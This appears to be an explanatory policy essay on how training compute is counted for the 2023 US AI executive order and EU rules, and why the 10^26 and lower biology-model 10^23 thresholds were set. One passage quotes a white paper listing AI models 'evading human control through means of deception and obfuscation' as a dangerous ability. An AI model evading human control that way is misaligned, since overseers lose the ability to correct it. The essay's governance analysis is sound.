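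BIS did not say which number format to assume. A cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, but only about 51,000 at 8 bits. The difference already mattered in practice when BIS published the proposal. According to Erben and colleagues, the AI company xAI had 100,000 H100s running in Memphis in July 2024. That cluster falls about one percent short of the threshold at 16 bits but reaches almost twice the threshold at 8 bits. The words "theoretical maximum" favour the faster 8-bit format, since developers had begun to train with it.

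BIS defined training as any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power", expressly including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler had argued for counting only pre-training, the first large run. They noted that research linking compute to performance was based on pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent, and at most about 14 percent, in the large models they knew of. They also considered it impractical for regulators to require a new total each time someone fine-tuned a model.

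The argument that post-training uses little compute has since become weaker. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, mostly to improve its reasoning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, says in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* that pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but that developers have since come to rely much more on other methods. If post-training takes a fifth of the total, a model could use 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and still exceed 10^26 in total.

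Reinforcement learning is also harder to count. The model produces many attempts at a task, and the developer scores them and uses the scores to adjust the weights. Producing the attempts can take far more operations than adjusting the weights. An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss over 99 percent of the operations. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the program produced the moves specifically to train itself.

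BIS's proposal included post-training but left unclear whether to add it to pre-training. The order applied to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which suggests adding up all the training, whereas BIS's proposal applied to a "training run" above that number. If a company used 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning three months later, it had a model above the threshold but arguably no single run above it. BIS probably did not intend this result, since it had deliberately included later training, but a company could have defended the literal reading.

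### Low-precision arithmetic

The order did not distinguish between an operation on 8-bit numbers and one on 32-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, so a developer that switches from 16 bits to 8 will reach the threshold in half the time and for about half the money.

Counting all operations equally, regardless of precision, makes sense if the aim is to estimate what a model can do, though it may seem to penalize efficiency unfairly. Erben and colleagues observe that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. The European Commission also counts operations this way.

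Some experimental models store most of their weights in a single bit each, which lets the computer replace multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations such a model actually performs. They suggest that the six in the formula might fall to as little as 0.16, but they base this figure on energy use. An addition uses less energy than a multiplication, but if each counts as one operation, the total falls by much less. The Commission's rule of counting operations equally supports the higher figure.

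### Abandoned runs and generated data

The European Union had to settle most of these questions because its 2024 AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission's guidelines, published in July 2025, are the most detailed official counting rules so far. They do not apply to the US thresholds, but the arithmetic is the same. The guidelines have mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission became able to impose fines, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains.

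Under the Commission's general rule, a developer should count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans" does not count. A company that tries ten designs on a small scale, picks the best and trains it from scratch can therefore leave out all ten trials. Tests of the finished model, including red-teaming, do not count either. Erben and colleagues had also recommended ignoring discarded experiments, arguing that they advance the field in general rather than a particular model.

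*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes instead that developers count every operation a project uses. This total would better reflect the computing that went into creating a model, and would prevent arguments about which experiments contributed to it. But it would be a worse guide to the model's abilities, since a careless company could use twice as many operations as a careful one to produce the same model.

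Under BIS's proposal, whether a company had to report abandoned training runs would have depended on the size of each run. It would have had to report a run abandoned after 1.2 × 10^26 operations, even if it deleted the weights, but not ten abandoned runs of 2 × 10^25 operations each, because none was above the threshold.

A different counting problem arises when developers train a model on "synthetic" text generated by another model, which is increasingly common. Generating this text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a model with 405 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a model with 70 billion parameters, generating the text takes about 8 × 10^24 operations and training on it takes about 4 × 10^24. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the generated text, and so needs to generate ten times as much, generation takes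 about 8 × 10^25 operations.

The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, including for samples the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to select the ten. In the example above, the smaller model would be below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations counting only its own training, but well above it once the developer added the compute used to generate the text. Failed experiments in generating data are exempt if the developer discards the results.

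Erben and colleagues would have preferred to leave most synthetic data out of the count, because a developer can reuse it for many models and someone inspecting a dataset may be unable to tell which parts a model wrote. They acknowledged that the AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data among the things to count, which left the Commission little choice. The Commission did accept that publicly accessible synthetic data is hard to identify, and it exempts that data. This creates an odd incentive, since a developer might be able to lower its total by publishing the data it generated.

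### Models built on earlier models

Developers sometimes continue training from the weights of an existing model, or merge the weights of several, instead of starting from scratch. The Commission adds the compute used to train the earlier weights to the new model's total. If a company took Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and trained it with another 7 × 10^25, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^26. The wording of the 2023 order would probably have led to the same total. Under BIS's proposal, the company would have been treated as carrying out only the later run of 7 × 10^25 operations and might not have had to report anything.

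Adding up the operations used to train separate models can exaggerate the abilities of a model that combines them. Erben and colleagues considered a developer that joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture-of-experts model. They recommended counting only the largest contributor, or 10^25, because joining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They admitted that a developer could exploit this by joining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's approach adds all ten to get 10^26, which closes that loophole but may overstate the model's abilities. When the merged models share an ancestor, Erben and colleagues would count the ancestor's compute only once.

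When a small "student" model is distilled from a large "teacher", the Commission does not count the operations used to train the teacher towards the student's total. A company that copies the teacher's weights must count those operations, but one that trains a student on the teacher's answers need not, although it may have to count the operations used to produce those answers. Harned noted that, under the EU rules, a company could train a very large teacher, never offer it in Europe, and sell only the student there. Some American legislators have tried to prevent this. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* describes New York's RAISE Act of December 2025 as covering models distilled from a model above its compute and cost thresholds, whereas California's law on frontier models does not address distillation.

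Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model takes on the duties of its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. Many companies keep their training compute secret, so the modifier may not be able to find out the original total. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that when the total is unknown and the EU classes the original model as posing systemic risk, the modifier can use a third of the EU threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

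## Why did the order choose training compute, and why 10^26?

The order based a legal duty on training compute, which is only indirectly related to danger. Researchers have argued in detail for using compute, but there is much less evidence of why the order set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

The two fullest defences of compute as a trigger, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, came out in 2024, after the order, so they can justify the choice but cannot show what the drafters had in mind. A shorter version of the case appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with 24 authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It argued that developers should know before training a model whether the rules would cover it. Nobody can observe a model's performance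 at that point, so a regulator would have to look at inputs such as data, algorithms and compute. Compute is a single number, while data and algorithms differ in too many ways to rank on one scale.

### Scaling laws

The main argument for using compute is that models trained with more of it are, on average, more capable. The evidence comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They relate training compute to "loss", a measure of the error in a model's predictions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, and its loss is high if it gave the actual next token a low probability. Researchers usually measure loss on text they kept out of training, so that a model cannot do well by memorising.

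In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that the loss of language models followed a power law:

loss ∝ (training compute)^−0.05

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of roughly 11 percent. If the law held that far, going from 10^24 operations to 10^26 would cut the loss by about a fifth. The formula applies when the developer divides the extra compute sensibly between more parameters and more text. DeepMind's later figure of 20 tokens per parameter corrected earlier advice on that split. Because the curve is regular, a developer can train several small models and forecast the loss of a large one before paying to train it.

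Officials want to know whether a model can help someone make a weapon, though, and they can't learn that from its loss. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore separates performance, meaning loss, from capabilities, meaning what the model can do in practice. Scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, also tend to rise with compute, but abilities improve less smoothly than loss. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could hardly add, subtract or multiply. At about 2 × 10^22 operations, accuracy jumped well above chance and then kept improving. On some other tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, although Heim and Koessler note that some of these declines reversed in still larger models.

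Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real. Sceptics think the scoring produces them. If a sum counts as wrong unless every digit is right, a model that steadily gets more digits right will score near zero for a long time and then seem to improve suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since a self-driving car either crashes or does not. They also doubt that a smoother measure would make forecasting easy, because someone has to choose the measure, and different choices would give different forecasts. For example, a wrong answer in mathematics might count as nearly right because it is numerically close, or because only one step of the working was wrong. Their reply seems right for a regulator's purposes, because an official who needs to know when a model will be able to complete a cyberattack learns little from a smooth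 improvement in its failed attempts.

These jumps make compute a poor predictor of any particular ability. For example, nobody can use a scaling law to calculate how many operations it takes to train a model that can design a pathogen. But the jumps are also a reason for governments to examine models larger than any built before, since those are the most likely to have new abilities. The order's threshold is therefore easier to defend as a way to identify unprecedented models than as an estimate of the compute at which models become dangerous.

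Heim and Koessler describe the argument as a chain in which more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Every link is imperfect, and the risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Some critics, including the computer scientist Sara Hooker, think it is an even worse proxy than that.

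Scaling laws also describe past training runs and might not hold for future ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that developers will run out of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. After that, extra compute may bring smaller gains unless synthetic or private data can make up for the shortage.

### Evasion, outside checks and cost

Compute also has a practical advantage. Heim and Koessler emphasise that a developer cannot easily reduce it without making the model less capable. A company might be able to adjust a model to score just below a benchmark limit while keeping nearly all its useful abilities, but training with fewer operations and the same methods would produce a weaker model.

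Better algorithms weaken this argument. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that found that improvements in language-model algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. Heim and Koessler call this natural progress and fairly distinguish it from evasion, but it still makes a threshold go out of date.

Since developers can estimate compute in advance, a rule can also require precautions during training, such as securing the model's weights. A thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist, so protection that starts only after a worrying test result may come too late.

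Outsiders can also check compute to some extent. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or the model's design, whereas checking a model's abilities requires access to the model. But no cloud company can confirm how much compute a developer used in its own data centre, and no one can tell from rental records alone whether a customer used the chips for one huge run or fifty smaller ones.

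The remaining advantage is that large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, close to Clark's lowest estimate. A developer that can afford such a run can presumably also afford to meet the reporting requirements. This protection weakens over time. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost $7 million after seven years, and many more organisations could afford it.

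### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would use compute only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, because it is such a crude measure. They think more burdensome requirements need better measures behind them. Exceeding a compute threshold can justify a fairly light requirement, such as notifying the government or testing the model, but a burdensome and lasting one, such as limiting who may use the model, should depend on the test results. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches the same conclusion.

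Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant is above a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it is. EU law requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they pose to society. A platform with 44 million users may be just as harmful, but the EU had to choose a cutoff.

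Heim and Koessler would let a threshold immediately trigger a few precautions, such as stronger security for the weights, if the developer could drop those precautions once the model proved safe. They would not use compute to address discrimination in hiring, which depends on how an employer uses a model, or breaches of copyright and privacy, which small models can also cause. They also would not make liability in court depend on a threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, however, suggests that judges might consider a model's training compute when deciding whether its developer should have foreseen some harm. The two positions are compatible because compute would be only one piece of evidence in the case.

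The 2023 order mostly fits this pattern, because it required information, not safeguards. Heim and Koessler expected that companies would still feel pressure to test their models and protect the weights, to avoid looking irresponsible in their reports, and they approved of that pressure. But the order's interim conditions gave the developer of a large, harmless model no way to prove that it was harmless and stop reporting. The EU's AI Act has a procedure for this.

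### Where 10^26 appeared in 2023

None of these arguments leads to a particular number, and the order does not explain why it uses 10^26. The closest match in the policy literature is in an appendix to the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues. They suggested that a regulator could treat any foundation model above some level of training compute as potentially dangerous, and gave 10^26 operations as an example. Later in the appendix they proposed exempting models below a threshold, again using 10^26 as an example, so that small and academic developers would know the rules did not apply to them. They estimated that the compute alone for a run of this size would cost nearly $100 million or more. They wrote that they had no "definite recommendation".

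Their two uses of the number need different evidence. A regulator can treat larger models as potentially dangerous if it believes only that some of them might be, but to exempt all smaller models, it has to be confident that none has a reasonable chance of being dangerous, which is much harder to establish. The appendix shows that capabilities generally grow with compute but gives no evidence that they become dangerous near 10^26 operations.

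The white paper's examples of dangerous abilities also closely match the three in the order's definition. Its phrase "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" is almost identical to the order's wording. The main difference is personalised disinformation, which the white paper lists and the order's definition leaves out.

Most likely, the drafters had read the white paper or the two texts shared a source. The white paper first appeared in July 2023, but its current version is dated 7 November, eight days after Biden signed the order, so that version alone cannot prove that the number or the wording appeared in the white paper before the order.

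*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists several others who supported compute thresholds in 2023. On 12 July, Gillian Hadfield, who also contributed to the white paper, and her colleagues called for a national registry of large AI models. On 20 October, ten days before the order, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed requiring computing providers to know who their customers were, an idea close to the order's cloud provision. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published their proposal on 31 October, the day after the order, so the published version could not have influenced it.

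These proposals came from a small circle of people. Tim Fist of CNAS co-wrote the white paper, and Heim, Jack Clark and Paul Scharre commented on it. Their involvement helps explain how an example in an appendix could become familiar in Washington, but it is not evidence that any of them chose the number in the order.

### Was it meant to catch the models after GPT-4?

People often explain the number by saying that the White House set the threshold just above GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. A Biden administration official reportedly said something similar. *The AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, quotes a TIME report about a briefing on the order. An attendee told TIME that the official had said the threshold would not capture current models but probably would capture the most advanced models of the next generation.

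An unnamed listener attributed the remark to an unnamed official, so its exact wording may not be reliable. Its substance is believable because it dates from the time of the order and fits the models that existed then. But as reported, the official did not mention GPT-4 or say how far above existing models the threshold was meant to be.

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies that the administration had tried to take a "light touch", including in the order (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024, transcript). He also pointed out that the Defense Department had paid for earlier technologies such as radar and the first microprocessors, which helped the government understand them, whereas private companies were paying for advanced AI. That difference is a reason to collect reports, and a light touch favours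 a high threshold, but neither explains the choice of 10^26 over, say, 6 × 10^25.

Like the official, outside observers concluded from the number itself that the threshold was meant for future models. The day after the signing, Timothy B. Lee wrote in Understanding AI that training GPT-4 was rumoured to have taken about 2 × 10^25 operations. The threshold was five times that figure, and he expected the next generation of models to exceed it. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler also described the order's thresholds as designed for future models. They estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which put the order's threshold at the top of that range.

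If the rumour was right, the threshold was five times GPT-4's compute, so "just above GPT-4" is an exaggeration. With the largest runs growing fourfold a year, that gap represents about 14 months of growth, which fits an intention to skip existing models and catch their successors. That intention may also explain the exact figure, if the drafters wanted a round power of ten. A threshold of 10^25 would have caught GPT-4 itself, and 10^27 would have been fifty times GPT-4's compute, or nearly three years of growth.

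This is an inference, and it could be true even if the drafters took the figure from the white paper or wanted a line at around $100 million. None of these accounts mentions a calculation or an experiment linking 10^26 operations to a particular danger.

A regulator who sets the threshold above all existing models also assumes that those models are safe enough to ignore. Heim and Koessler say that a regulator who chooses 10^26 should believe that no current model has worrying abilities, even after post-training. They cite estimates that improvements made after the first large training run can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and they suggest that regulators could therefore leave a margin of about a factor of ten for techniques not yet invented. The order seems to have had no such margin. If the drafters thought that a model trained with 10^26 operations would need oversight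 because of its abilities, a tenfold margin would have put the threshold at 10^25, which would have covered GPT-4.

### Was the number arbitrary?

Lee was right if by "arbitrary" he meant that a nearby number would have worked as well, because nothing happens to a model at 10^26 operations that does not happen at 9 × 10^25. The EU's threshold of 45 million users is arbitrary in the same way. Others thought the line sensible, including Zvi Mowshowitz, who judged in *On the Executive Order* that the White House had set the compute thresholds "reasonably and conservatively". The threshold would have a more serious fault if it were unrelated to danger or burdened people who posed none.

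Ben Horowitz objected to limits on mathematics and argued that such rules assume a future in which a few big companies build all the most capable models. ABC News quoted him as saying that officials imagine they can hold up "flaming hoops" and the companies will jump through them. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, feared that such rules would crush AI start-ups.

This objection mostly fails against the federal order, because a start-up that could spend $70 million or more on chips for one run could afford to report it. Horowitz's worry is stronger in the long run, because smaller companies would gradually cross a fixed threshold of operations as chips became cheaper. The California bill, which he also attacked, addressed this by covering only models that cost at least $100 million to build, so a run of 10^26 operations could fall outside the bill as chip prices fell.

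The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, defended the number in a letter to Andreessen Horowitz in the summer of 2024. According to ABC News, he called it a clear way to exempt many models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. He wrote that developers had already tested the publicly released models for highly hazardous abilities and that the bill would not cover those models. By this reasoning, 10^26 is roughly the upper limit of the compute used to train the tested models, so Wiener could defend it without claiming that every model above it is dangerous.

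His argument partly answers the charge that the threshold was arbitrary, but it does not fully justify 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of that summer, had used 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Tests on models of that size could justify exempting similar models, but they could not show that a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations was safe, and the bill would have exempted that one too. Anderljung and colleagues had also warned that a new model might be riskier than a tested one despite using less compute, because it had better data or a more efficient algorithm.

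Wiener's bill also used the number to impose safety obligations, whereas the White House had chosen it for reporting requirements. Heim and Koessler think that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, other things being equal. The bill kept the same number and added only the cost test to limit which models it covered.

Yacine Jernite, who leads policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, told the Associated Press that the measure had emerged in "good faith" before the order but was already becoming obsolete. Developers were getting more out of smaller models, and the threshold ignored how many people used a product. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute accepted that such thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but he thought this was a poor reason to do nothing. He suspected that some opponents wanted to avoid any regulation. That may be true of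 some, but it does not answer Jernite, who was asking for a better measure.

The best defence of 10^26 is that the order treated it as temporary. A temporary number needs less justification than a permanent one, if someone revises it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering a threshold automatically as algorithms improve, much as US law adjusts some dollar amounts for inflation. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every nine months, a threshold of 10^26 would fall to about 6 × 10^24 in three years.

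But there are also arguments for raising a threshold. Heim and Koessler would consider raising it if the models above it turned out to be harmless, or if it began to cover many small developers. Some contributors to the white paper preferred to define the frontier by new and broad capabilities, for example by covering models that use more compute than any already in use. That threshold would rise whenever a larger model came into use. The order left the choice to the Commerce Department, whose proposed rule kept 10^26 and never took effect.

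People were still arguing about the number in 2026. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) called training compute a "workable proxy" for the frontier but wanted definitions that changed over time and focused on capabilities. In June, President Trump signed an order on testing AI models before release, under which the government would keep its benchmarking process classified. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, bet that the secrecy was meant to hide officials' failure to agree on any threshold better than 10^26.

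## Why did models trained on biological sequences get a threshold a thousand times lower?

The general threshold spared most universities and small companies because few could afford to reach it. The biological threshold protected them much less. If renting the computing power for a 16-bit run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, a run of 10^23 costs about $140,000, which a university laboratory could pay out of a research grant.

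The order does not explain why the threshold for biology models was so much lower, but two reasons fit the evidence. Policymakers feared that even a modest biology model might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Most of the leading biology models of 2023 had also used hundreds of times less compute than GPT-4, so a threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered none of them.

### What the models learn

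A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Biologists write each kind as a letter, so a protein can be written as a string of letters, often a few hundred long. DNA and RNA are written with four letters each. Cells use the sequence of DNA to make RNA, and RNA to make proteins. A protein's sequence largely determines the shape it folds into, and its shape determines much of what it does.

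Developers can train a model on these strings much as they would on text, by hiding some of the letters and adjusting the model until it is good at filling them in. The model thereby learns patterns that evolution left in the sequences, including which changes a protein can tolerate and which distant parts of the string end up side by side when the protein folds.

Some of these models predict a protein's shape. Others design new proteins, find the stretches of DNA that control genes, or predict whether a drug will bind to its target. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explained in 2024 that the boundaries between these categories are loose. For example, DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 to predict shapes, and researchers later adapted it to predict whether changing a single amino acid in a human protein would disrupt the protein's function.

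### Why a small model could matter

The same flexibility worries people who study biological weapons. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that accurate predictions speed up work on any biological agent, whether a vaccine or a pathogen. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warned in its guide to the order that people could use such tools to design new pathogens or toxins, or to get past the screening meant to catch them.

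The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024), a submission to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, argues that language models mainly give more people access to existing knowledge. A biology model might instead produce something new, and so increase the greatest harm a skilled person could do.

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model barely covers this danger, because its weapons example includes only help for non-experts. A novice can do little with an amino acid sequence, though a chatbot might help them do more. The Center cites a test in which GPT-4 gave step-by-step instructions for using a protein-design program.

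The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* also notes that someone who designed a weapon on a computer would still have to make it physically and test whether it worked. The Belfer Center at Harvard University attributes the risk to a combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing. It regards AI-assisted pathogen design as the most serious long-term danger, but thinks the most immediate danger is that language models and openly available biology tools will make existing methods easier to follow. If that is right, the order set its looser threshold for some of the models that posed the more urgent risk.

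The order dealt with manufacturing separately, by requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen their orders. This requirement outlasted the reporting provisions. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Executive Order 14292 renewed it after Trump revoked the 2023 order.

### Where did 10^23 come from?

A protein model could hardly have reached 10^26 operations, because there was not enough data to train it on. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the main public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences. With an average of 200 amino acids per sequence and one token per amino acid, that is 1.4 trillion tokens. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, so a model trained on all of this data once would need about 12 trillion parameters to reach the general threshold. A model sized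 by DeepMind's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would have 70 billion parameters and take about 6 × 10^23 operations to train.

DeepMind worked out that ratio for text, so it may not suit proteins, and DNA databases hold much more data. Still, the calculation shows why a government that wanted reports on biology models needed a separate, much lower threshold, though not why that threshold should be 10^23 rather than 10^22 or 10^24.

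Neither the order nor BIS's later proposal gives a reason, and no official explanation seems to be public. The nearest thing to an expert explanation comes from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which in December 2024 called 10^23 operations "the current frontier" and said the government should revisit the figure regularly. That description was already out of date, because six months earlier an American company had announced a model trained with ten times as many operations.

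The thousandfold difference between the order's two thresholds roughly matches the difference in training computation between language and biology models in autumn 2023. Epoch AI found that leading biology models, such as Meta's ESM2-15B, had used 10^22 operations or more, and that over a dozen were within a factor of ten of the lower threshold. GPT-4 was rumoured to have used 2 × 10^25 operations, between 200 and 2,000 times as many as models in that range.

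Both thresholds also left room for about a year of growth. Epoch AI calculated that the compute used for biology models had been growing by a factor of eight to ten each year. At that rate, a developer at 10^22 operations would have reached the biology threshold in about a year, while the general threshold was about 14 months of growth above GPT-4. The drafters may have chosen the next round power of ten above most existing models in both cases. This is an inference from the numbers, and one Chinese model does not fit it because it was already well above 10^23 when Biden signed the order. No known evidence connects 10^23 operations with a dangerous ability.

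### Which models exceeded it?

The exception was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap Research. Its developers trained its 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^23 operations. They used 768 Nvidia A100 chips from January to June 2023. Epoch AI notes that the total may be higher, because the developers wrote in July that training was continuing.

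The model was the best known of those above the biological threshold in 2023, at six times the limit. The US government was unlikely to receive a report on it, because the order gave Commerce no practical way to make a developer in China file one. The provision on foreign customers of US cloud services would not have helped, even if the developers had rented American chips, because it used only the 10^26 figure.

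An American model, ESM3, soon followed. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up led by former Meta researchers, announced it on 25 June 2024. The company's chief scientist, Alex Rives, told Fortune (2024) that it had trained ESM3 with more computation than any other model of its kind. The launch page, Biohub's *ESM3*, reports that the largest version has 98 billion parameters and was trained with more than 10^24 operations, more than ten times the threshold.

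It is unclear whether EvolutionaryScale reported ESM3 to the government. On the launch page, the company promises to keep "stakeholders in government" informed and to assess the risks of its models before releasing them, but it does not mention the order or a report to Commerce. This omission is weak evidence either way, because BIS had to keep survey answers confidential. The order also directed Commerce to demand information, so the company probably had to report only if BIS asked. BIS sent its only known survey five months before the launch, to companies it has not named.

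EvolutionaryScale also released a small version of ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, for anyone to download. A model of that size would need about 12 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 operations, more than eight times Epoch AI's estimate for all public protein sequences, so the small version was almost certainly below the threshold. The order covered the version that EvolutionaryScale kept on its own servers, where it could monitor users, but not the public version, which it could not recall once people had downloaded it. The company had at least removed some virus and toxin data before training the public version.

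The third model, Evo 2, came from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. It has 40 billion parameters and learns from DNA instead of proteins. Arc trained it on roughly 9 trillion letters of DNA, using about 2 × 10^24 operations, or twenty times the threshold. Arc released it in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order, so no reporting duty applied by then. But Arc had probably done much of the training before the revocation, when Commerce could still have asked for a report because the order covered work in progress.

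Judging by these three models, growth in the compute used for the largest biology models appears to have slowed sharply. From mid-2023 to early 2025, the largest known training run rose from about 6 × 10^23 operations to about 2 × 10^24, a little over threefold. At Epoch AI's rate of eight to ten times a year, it would have risen at least thirtyfold. That rate describes the whole field over six years, not only its largest models, and drug companies may have trained bigger models in private. Even so, the threshold would probably have applied to far fewer developers than the trend implied in early 2024.

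Developers have kept releasing large biology projects without any federal duty to report them. In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released a protein language model, a structure-prediction model and a map of 6.8 billion proteins, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026). Biohub, where Rives is now head of science, describes the models as open.

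### What does "primarily" mean?

The lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied only to a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Without the word "primarily", developers would have had to report many ordinary chatbots as biology models. Large language models had been passing 10^23 operations since GPT-3 in 2020, and training data that covers most of the public web will include some DNA and protein sequences.

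But the word "primarily" also excluded models with considerable biological knowledge from the lower threshold. Galactica, Meta's 2022 language model for scientific work, has 120 billion parameters and took more than 10^23 operations to train. Its training data included two large biological databases, UniProt and RefSeq, but much more text. Epoch AI concluded that Galactica probably fell outside the biological threshold because sequences were not the majority of its data. It was also far below the general threshold, so a new model like it could have gone unreported.

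Epoch AI gave a more serious example. A language model that uses 10^25 operations is typically trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Its developer could include every known protein sequence, about 1.4 trillion tokens, and the data would still be mostly text. The biological threshold would therefore not apply, and the model would fall below the general threshold of 10^26. Yet about 1.4 × 10^24 operations would have been used to train it on proteins, which is fourteen times the biological threshold and more than EvolutionaryScale's stated minimum for training ESM3. A rule that counted only the operations used on biological data would have covered this model without covering ordinary chatbots.

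The order also did not specify how to measure a majority. Counting tokens is the natural method, since each token takes about the same amount of computation, but a developer could instead count files, bytes or separate datasets and get a different answer. Fine-tuning complicates this further. One group further trained a Llama language model with 7 billion parameters on instructions about proteins. The later training was largely biological, but Epoch AI treated the model as outside the rule because its training as a whole was mostly text.

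ESM3 raises the question of what counts as sequence data. EvolutionaryScale trained it on the shapes and functions of proteins as well as their sequences, and converted the shapes into strings of symbols so the model could process them the same way. A lawyer could have argued that writing a shape as a string of symbols does not make it a "sequence". That argument would probably have failed for ESM3. The company trained it on billions of proteins and added hundreds of millions of predicted shapes and functions, so most of the data seems to have been true sequences. The same argument might have worked for a model trained mainly on shapes, even if it was just as good at designing proteins.

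Developers could have evaded the lower threshold fairly cheaply. The developer of a protein model that needed 3 × 10^23 operations could have trained it on slightly more text than protein data. This would have roughly doubled the chip rental cost, from about $400,000 to $800,000, and might have produced a more useful model that users could question about its designs.

The "primarily" test also applied to biological sequence data from any organism. Epoch AI found that only about 2 percent of the entries in UniProtKB, the main annotated protein database, came from viruses, and only some of those were from known pathogens. All the computation used to train a model on plant proteins would have counted towards the threshold, even though a small model trained entirely on dangerous viruses might have fallen far below it.

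### The separate survey

BIS's proposed rule of September 2024 left out biology models. The Federal Register notice says they "will be addressed in a separate survey" but gives no reason.

One likely reason is cost. An agency that proposes a rule must consider its effect on small organisations, and BIS certified that this one would not significantly affect many of them, because training above the thresholds required "vast computing power". That was true at 10^26 operations but much less so at the biological threshold of 10^23. Even on a higher estimate that Epoch AI published in 2026, of "high millions of dollars" for 10^24 operations, a run at the biological threshold would cost less than $1 million.

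BIS's notice defined a small business as one with up to $47 million in annual revenue and up to 1,500 employees. EvolutionaryScale had raised $142 million, according to Fortune, but as a start-up it might well have met that test. Adding the biological threshold to the rule would have made BIS's certification harder to defend.

BIS would also have needed to rewrite its questions. It wanted to ask how well developers had red-teamed their models, but red-teaming is difficult in biology, according to the Johns Hopkins Center. Evaluators can test a chatbot by asking it questions, but most biology models do not answer in ordinary language. Trying to get a dangerous design out of one might create a new hazard, and other countries might mistake a government test of this kind for weapons work. The Center recommended testing harmless stand-ins for the dangerous ability and keeping detailed results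 private.

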